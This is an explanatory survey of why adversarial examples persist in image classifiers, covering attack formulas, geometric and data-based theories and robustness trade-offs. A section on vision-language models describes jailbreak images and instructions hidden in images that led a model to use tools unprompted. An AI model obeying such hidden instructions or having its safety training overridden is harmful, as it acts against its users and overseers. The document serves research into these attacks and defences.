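# Why adversarial examples persist in image classifiers, and whether the same causes explain attacks on generative and multimodal models

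## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. A person sees the same picture in both the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier (a network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list) gives them different labels, often with high confidence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks beyond classification, on networks that detect objects, track them or divide a scene into regions, and later work has added attacks on chat assistants that accept images.

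The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published figure "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is under two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), gave the field its most familiar illustration, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, labelled differently after a shift of 0.007 in each pixel value. That is roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

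### The formal definition

Write $x$ for an image (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript $p$ specifies how that change is measured. Under the max norm ($p=\infty$), the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. Under the L2 norm ($p=2$), it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the max norm. Each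 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

The budget only approximates the condition that the true label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could be expected to recognise. A small budget also excludes changes that people notice but disregard, such as a printed patch in one corner. Akhtar and colleagues therefore give a broader definition that includes any image people would still accept as clean. Most research, however, concerns small additive changes.

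### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network's output for $x$ disagrees with $y$. An attacker adjusts the image instead, keeping the weights fixed. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label and looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$ and looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ as small as possible.

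Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step often suffices for an untargeted attack:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to plus or minus one, so the attack moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

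Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects it each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

In this formula $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves an image outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The search usually begins at a random point near the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but conceded that the restarts could have missed isolated perturbations with much higher loss.

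Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. With ordinary training, even the upper bound can be zero. One standard network in their study correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none of them under attack at 8/255.

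Both formulas require the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker who knows the weights works in a white-box setting. In a black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know them and can either query the target model or build the attack on a surrogate model whose weights are known, hoping that it also works on the target. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not optimised for.

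### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Many VLMs are assembled from existing parts. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) describes a simple example, the open assistant LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter called the projector. The encoder $g$ turns an image $X_v$ into a set of vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The projector multiplies these by a learned matrix $W$ to give $H_v = W Z_v$, vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes $H_v$ together with the user's text, much as if the image were extra words. More recent accounts, such as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describe the projector as a small multilayer network that does the same job.

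Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages and left the encoder unchanged in both. They first used 595,000 image-caption pairs to adjust $W$ alone, then 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images to adjust both $W$ and the language model.

That encoder was CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in a shared space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) for all $N \times N$ combinations. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy, which penalises failures to match each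 image to its text within the batch and each text to its image. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step contrasts the true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image with short descriptions of the candidate classes and choosing the closest. It has adversarial examples when used this way too. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that a VLM inherits such weaknesses from its encoder, because the encoder passes a misleading vector to everything downstream. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights, so an attacker can use CLIP as a surrogate for a VLM with a similar encoder.

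### Three aims of an attack on a VLM

A VLM can fail in more ways than a classifier, which can only give a wrong label. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants. In a misrecognition attack, the altered image makes the model perceive different content, so that it describes a dog as a truck, while its safety training stays intact. A jailbreak image is meant to make the model comply with requests that its safety training should make it refuse. Injected instructions are commands that the user never gave, hidden in an image. In one experiment that Jain and colleagues describe, altered images caused a model to use software tools when the user's text had not asked it to.

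Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 20 concern misrecognition, 21 jailbreaks and 14 control through injected instructions, and most of the rest concern tampering with training data. They classify each study by its primary aim but acknowledge that the aims overlap, since a perturbation that corrupts what the model perceives may also weaken its safeguards.

Only misrecognition fits the definition of an adversarial example given above, because the picture has a true content that the model gets wrong. With a jailbreak image, the error lies in the answer to the request, and the content of the picture may hardly matter. The attacker therefore optimizes the probability that the output contains forbidden material instead of the loss on a label. A jailbreak image also has to get a signal through the encoder and the projector that then overrides what the language model learned in safety training. The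 causes of misrecognition in classifiers might explain how the signal gets through, but not how it overrides safety training. This may help explain why, in the evidence discussed later, misrecognition attacks built on surrogates transfer to deployed systems while jailbreak images mostly do not.

### The facts to be explained

Researchers have found adversarial examples almost everywhere they have looked. Szegedy and colleagues found them for every network they studied and every image they tried. They also found them for linear classifiers with no hidden layers, including one so heavily regularised (held to small weights) that it got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong. An explanation that relies on the complexity of deep networks, or on one training method, is too narrow to account for these results.

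Random noise does much less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, left accuracy at 51%. The harmful directions must be rare among all possible directions, yet nearly every image has one in which a small change causes an error.

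Adversarial perturbations usually look like noise to people, even when the classifier is simple enough to inspect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell threes from sevens, for which they could compute the most damaging perturbation exactly. This perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet to a human eye it had no obvious connection to the difference between a three and a seven.

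Attacks made for one network also work on others, at rates that vary widely. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations that always fooled the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two-thirds, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the larger size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the images at the larger size. Shared training data evidently makes transfer more likely, but some transfer occurs without it. Some perturbations, called universal, also work across many different images.

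Finally, adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs generated as it trains) improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With ordinary training, a network that Mądry and colleagues tested reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The benefit depends on training with attacks rather than arbitrary distortions. In the earlier MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on attacked digits cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

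### Why the cause remains in dispute

The surveys *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) both call the cause of adversarial examples an open question. Some proposed causes contradict each other. The 2017 survey includes both the view that classifiers are too linear and the view that they are not flexible enough for their task. Zhang and colleagues list further candidates and objections to them. One candidate is reliance on fine, high-frequency detail that people barely notice, but networks are also vulnerable to low-frequency changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still found no consensus on the mechanism.

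Explanations are hard to test partly because the space of possible images is so large. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) observes that confirming a hypothesis directly would often require examining the whole neighbourhood of an image. That is impossible in thousands of dimensions, so researchers rely on more indirect kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can establish.

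A proof can show that adversarial examples must exist for every model that meets certain assumptions. How much it explains depends on whether real images and trained networks meet those assumptions, which the proof cannot establish.

Researchers can test whether training data contributes to the vulnerability of real networks by changing the data while keeping the training procedure fixed. If the vulnerability changes, the data contributed to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Such evidence can establish one cause without ruling out others.

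Measurements inside a network can reveal how a perturbation acts, but a correlation between an internal property and fragility does not show which causes the other. Experiments that change one and measure the other give better evidence. Gorton and Lewis study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition. This result is consistent with superposition causing fragility, but equally consistent with something else causing both.

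An attempted repair tests an explanation by removing the supposed cause of adversarial examples. If the explanation is right, robust accuracy should rise. The test is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. A repair may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

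Tests on deployed systems show whether an attack matters outside the laboratory. If an attack developed on a surrogate model also works on the deployed system, that is evidence that the two share some weakness. But these tests reveal little about why an attack works or fails, because the experimenter sees only the system's answers. An attack could fail because the system uses a different encoder, has stronger safety training, or filters out the image before the model processes it.

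## Mathematical arguments from linearity and high dimension

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. They thought the strong nonlinearity of deep networks might create these pockets, but did not develop the idea. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

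A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, the output becomes

$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top\delta.$$

With a max-norm budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker raises the output most by changing every input by the full $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight. The output then shifts by

$$w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

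where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The budget per input stays fixed as $n$ grows, but the shift does not.

For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, a common size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, a single brightness level, changing each value shifts the output by only about 0.00004, but together the changes shift it by about 5.9. In a two-class logistic model, that shift would raise a probability of 50% to 99.7%.

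If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. This explains why random noise does much less damage than a chosen perturbation of the same size.

The argument extends to deep networks only if they are close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make them so because this makes them easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. They also took the success of their one-step attack as evidence of near-linearity, because the attack treats the loss as linear around the image. The attack made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 0.1, on inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. On handwritten digits, their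 budget allowed each pixel to change by 64 brightness levels, compared with one in the worked example.

### The objection that the signal grows too

The worked example leaves out the size of the ordinary output, $w^\top x$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this output also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the attack's shift to the output need not change. Suppose the evidence for the correct class, measured in the direction of the weights, averages $d$ per input. The ordinary output is then $dmn$, and the attack shifts it by a fraction $\epsilon/d$, regardless of $n$. If $d$ is 20 brightness levels, the output in the example is 118, and a shift of 5.9 hardly matters. High dimension therefore makes a linear model vulnerable only when most inputs carry little evidence for the correct class.

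Tanay and Griffin tested whether higher dimension makes a linear classifier easier to attack by enlarging MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by 51. The classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

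They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient to the boundary between the classes produces an image with a grey right half, which people would also call ambiguous.

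*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar objection and adds that the size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how far the image lies from the boundary. It also claims that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples under any such norm limit. That seems too strong, given the 99% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues produced on threes and sevens, unless those perturbations don't count as small. Tanay and Griffin come close to saying they don't, noting that people can easily see them. They also think the pattern does make sense, because it resembles an average three with an average seven subtracted from it. If so, the imperceptible, noise-like perturbations that fool deep networks would need another explanation.

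Tanay and Griffin's own proposal is boundary tilting. The decision boundary is the surface in image space where a classifier switches from one label to another. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes well where the images are, yet tilt so far along a direction in which the images barely vary that it passes very close to all of them.

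The algebra is short. Let $u$ be a direction of length one in which natural images do not vary, so that $u^\top x = 0$ for all of them, and replace the weights $w$ with $w' = w + ku$. On natural images the output is unchanged, because

$$w'^\top x = w^\top x + k\,u^\top x = w^\top x.$$

The distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is $|w'^\top x|/\|w'\|$. Since $\|w'\|$ grows with $k$, the smallest successful perturbation shrinks towards zero while accuracy stays unchanged.

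Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, confirmed that something similar is possible in a nonlinear network. They altered a network that reads house numbers from street photographs so that it responded strongly to directions of low variance. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median L2 perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how close the boundary is. Because they tilted the boundary deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training does the same. Tanay and Griffin argue that ordinary training does tilt boundaries when regularisation is weak, because tilting helps a model to fit its last few training examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

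### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

One might expect random noise to reveal a boundary so close to the images. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that in high dimension it usually will not. Suppose a flat boundary lies at L2 distance $\epsilon$ from an image, and draw a perturbation at random from a ball of radius $r \ge \epsilon$ around it. The probability that the perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

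$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$) and noise up to ten times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, this is about one in ten million. Only one direction leads straight to the boundary, and nearly all of a random perturbation's length lies along the others.

Sutton and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which two classes fill overlapping balls on either side of a flat boundary. As the dimension increases, the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate, yet almost every point has a small adversarial perturbation that can be found using the gradient. A perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary is also universal, in that it works on most other points of the same class. The model depends on a margin, however, because if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows,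 random noise crosses the boundary a fixed share of the time.

Sutton and colleagues looked for an adversarial perturbation of each image, then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a fixed multiple of the adversarial perturbation's size. The table shows the share of images with an adversarial perturbation and, among those, the share for which at least one random perturbation changed the classification. The figures for the first three collections are medians over two-class classifiers.

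| Test images | Had an adversarial perturbation | Flipped by noise up to 5 times as large | Flipped by noise up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |

ImageNet has by far the largest images, and noise flipped the fewest of them, as the theory predicts. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well. Noise flipped two images in five, but with a flat boundary, 2,000 draws at ten times the perturbation's size should flip only about one in 5,000. The real boundaries may curve around the images, or the attack may have missed the smallest perturbations. If the true minimum were half as large, the bound on each draw's chance of flipping the image would rise to about 1%, and 2,000 draws could easily include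 one that flips it.

The result also explains why noise makes a poor defence. Sutton and colleagues found that adding large random noise during training on CIFAR-10 sharply reduced accuracy without significantly reducing susceptibility to attack.

### Small error sets close to most points

So far we have assumed that a boundary is nearby. Arguments from concentration of measure, a family of results about how volume behaves in many dimensions, are meant to show that high dimension makes a nearby boundary unavoidable. For a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the height above the equator roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, so about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator. The same is true of any other equator.

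In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) created a task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a data point lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD, keeping the search on the starting point's sphere so that the true label could not change, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

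They proved that such errors have to be close. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Gilmer and colleagues plotted this curve with the constant set to one and found that it closely matched distances they measured from a million random points. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\sqrt{500}$ is 22.36, which gives an average distance of about 0.104.

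The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with a given area. A cap around one pole is, on average, further from random points than any other set of errors of the same total size. A cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 in three dimensions, far from most points, but at only 0.104 in 500 dimensions, just above the equator, where nearly all the points are. Any other set of errors of that size is even closer to a random point on average.

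Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models with three designs, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and all came close to the theoretical limit. On this task, better robustness therefore requires far fewer errors. For a model with a 1% error rate, doubling the average distance to the nearest error requires cutting that rate to about one in 600,000.

The argument does not apply to a model with no errors, and such models exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues found that a small network with squared activations reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data but not with a million examples. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell further but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, because training optimizes average performance rather than worst-case performance. *A Spectral View of Adversarially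 Robust Features* (2018) also argues that another method yields a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for an error rate. Any classifier with two or more classes must assign at least one of them no more than half the sphere. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half, and in high dimension almost every point lies near any set that large. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half the sphere, a random member of that class is either misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of a different label with probability at least

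$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right).$$

Here $V$ is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere, and $\epsilon$ is the distance along the surface. With $n = 500$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an evenly spread class ($V = 1$), the probability is about 95%. With $V = 20$, the formula guarantees nothing at that distance.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

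Natural images are far from evenly spread across the space of possible pixel values. They occupy a tiny, highly structured part of it, and most of the rest looks like static. Shafahi and colleagues therefore proved a version of the result for images, using the cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. This version also depends on how concentrated each class is, and it is much weaker for the max norm, the most commonly used measure of perturbation size. In high dimension, its simplest form gives no guarantee for any max-norm budget below 1, the full range of a pixel.

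In these theorems, any change of label also counts as a successful attack, even if the altered point truly belongs to the new class and so is not an adversarial example. For photographs, people decide the true class. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, include this judgment in their definition as an "oracle", a second classifier that supplies the true labels. They prove that a model can lose full robustness by using just one feature that the oracle does not need.

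Human vision is hard to reconcile with any claim that geometry alone makes adversarial examples inevitable. A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to human vision, yet people correctly label the altered photographs that fool networks. Either natural images violate the theorem's assumptions for changes this small, or human vision also has nearby errors that attackers have not found. Experiments on human perception bear on the second possibility.

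Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's width, so the enlarged digits are fundamentally no easier to attack. Ordinary classifiers did become more fragile on them, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling, which points to a weakness in ordinary training. When they compared CIFAR-10 photographs with digits enlarged to almost the same number of values, classifiers were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes each class less concentrated. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data,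 the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the true distribution of natural images.

Gilmer and colleagues checked their bound against MNIST by constructing an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate required. The digits vary mostly along a few directions, and the constructed errors lay far out along the main one. When Gilmer and colleagues instead placed errors along a direction of low variance, a set covering only 0.01% of the digits had an average distance of 0.084. This is an example of boundary tilting, and it suggests that on real images the placement of the errors matters more than their number.

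*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids this problem by applying the geometry to noise instead of images. It uses an isoperimetric inequality that assumes a normal distribution, which an experimenter can produce exactly by adding normal noise to a photograph. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in each input dimension and a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, at least half the copies lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. By comparison, the noise has a typical length of 22 in 500 dimensions. The guarantee applies to the noisy copies but not to the clean photograph.

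Another approach makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist in convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, for any fixed depth and any width. Because these networks are untrained, the theorem shows that adversarial examples can exist before training, but not that they must remain afterward.

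### A boundary that follows the images

If natural images occupy only a small part of the space, the position of the boundary relative to that part becomes the main question. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the common view that images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Networks that compress images and then rebuild them often manage with a tenth or a hundredth as many numbers as there are pixel values. (Researchers have also tried to measure the dimension of the regions that classifiers assign to each class.)

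Shamir and colleagues propose that a trained classifier's decision boundary closely follows the manifold. If the manifold were a flat sheet halfway up a room, with cats and dogs scattered across it, the boundary would be a nearly horizontal surface rather than a set of vertical walls, with shallow dimples that take it just below each cat and just above each dog. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the manifold in a fast phase of training, and the dimples then form in a slower one. Training data constrain the network only on the manifold, so its output can change very steeply in the directions that leave it. Shallow dimples are then enough to get the labels right, and gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones.

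On this account, an attacker moves an image a short distance off the manifold and across the boundary, into a region that the network labels "dog" but that contains no real dog pictures. The perturbation should be small because the output changes so steeply, and it should look like noise because it runs at right angles to the direction of real dog pictures. An attack restricted to the manifold should need a much larger change and should begin to look like the target class. Adversarial training would have to deepen the dimples, which would make the boundary turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes and may cause the network to misclassify some of them.

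Shamir and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a compression network to approximate the manifold around each image. They split ordinary PGD perturbations into parts along and perpendicular to the manifold. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the label, while the part along the manifold had hardly any effect. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes, and the results made visual sense. For example, one attack made an aeroplane look more like a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings.

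The finding that perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold is weaker evidence than it seems. If the manifold has a tenth or a hundredth of the dimensions of the space, a random direction has about 90% or 99% of its squared length outside the manifold. Attacks confined to the manifold are a better test, because they can be compared with attacks that may leave it. The evidence for the two phases of training is clearest in the two- and three-dimensional examples that Shamir and colleagues could draw. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary did drop during the first few passes through the data and then level off, but it was small before training began, as expected from concentration of measure.

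Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. In the spheres experiment, Gilmer and colleagues found them on the same surface the data came from, although that surface has only one dimension fewer than the space around it.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but they hope the common shape of the image manifold will help. That shape might explain why the boundaries of different networks lie close to the same images. It does not by itself explain why two networks should be vulnerable in the same directions, since thousands of directions lead off the manifold.

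## Mathematical arguments from data, model size and training

Ordinary training may fail to find a robust classifier even if one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known learning methods produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They regard human vision as evidence against the first. A robust classifier might also be less accurate, in which case training for accuracy would not select it.

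### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the two goals conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean only slightly shifted towards the label:

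$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. One weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so it has the wrong sign only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label. A classifier that uses the average is therefore about 99.9% accurate.

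An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features then has mean $-0.03y$, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this average falls to about 0.1%. The same budget is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

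No other classifier escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an error rate of $e$ on unaltered inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

In about 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features together point to the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so they conflict with the strong feature in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the ones in unaltered inputs, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy to 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy on unaltered inputs, the limit is 76%.

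More data would not help, because even the most accurate classifier possible, built with full knowledge of the distribution, is fragile. Changing the training objective does help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and slightly more informative weak features, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack but less than 1% under attack, while training on attacked inputs gives an accuracy of $p$ with or without an attack.

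The model also offers a reason why attacks transfer between classifiers. Any classifier trained for accuracy on this distribution will rely on the same weak features, so an attack that shifts them all against the label works on every such classifier.

The theorem covers only this artificial task, in which no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate. Human vision seems to show that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that networks might rely on such patterns even where a robust and accurate alternative exists. That is plausible, but it means the trade-off may be avoidable for photographs.

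Their experiments on MNIST gave results similar to the model's. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas an adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits. With more images, adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, as one would expect if extra data lets a network use weaker patterns.

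Evidence from larger networks is correlational. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller perturbations fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, the max-norm size of the perturbation is about 0.046 for a classifier with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The paper suggests that a model gains accuracy by becoming more sensitive to small differences, such as those between breeds of dog, and that the same sensitivity makes it easier to fool. But the 18 networks also differed in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Experiments that alter the training data are needed to test whether photographs contain patterns like the weak features.

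### How much data robust learning needs

Even when a classifier can be both accurate and robust, learning it may take more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form normally distributed clouds around opposite means:

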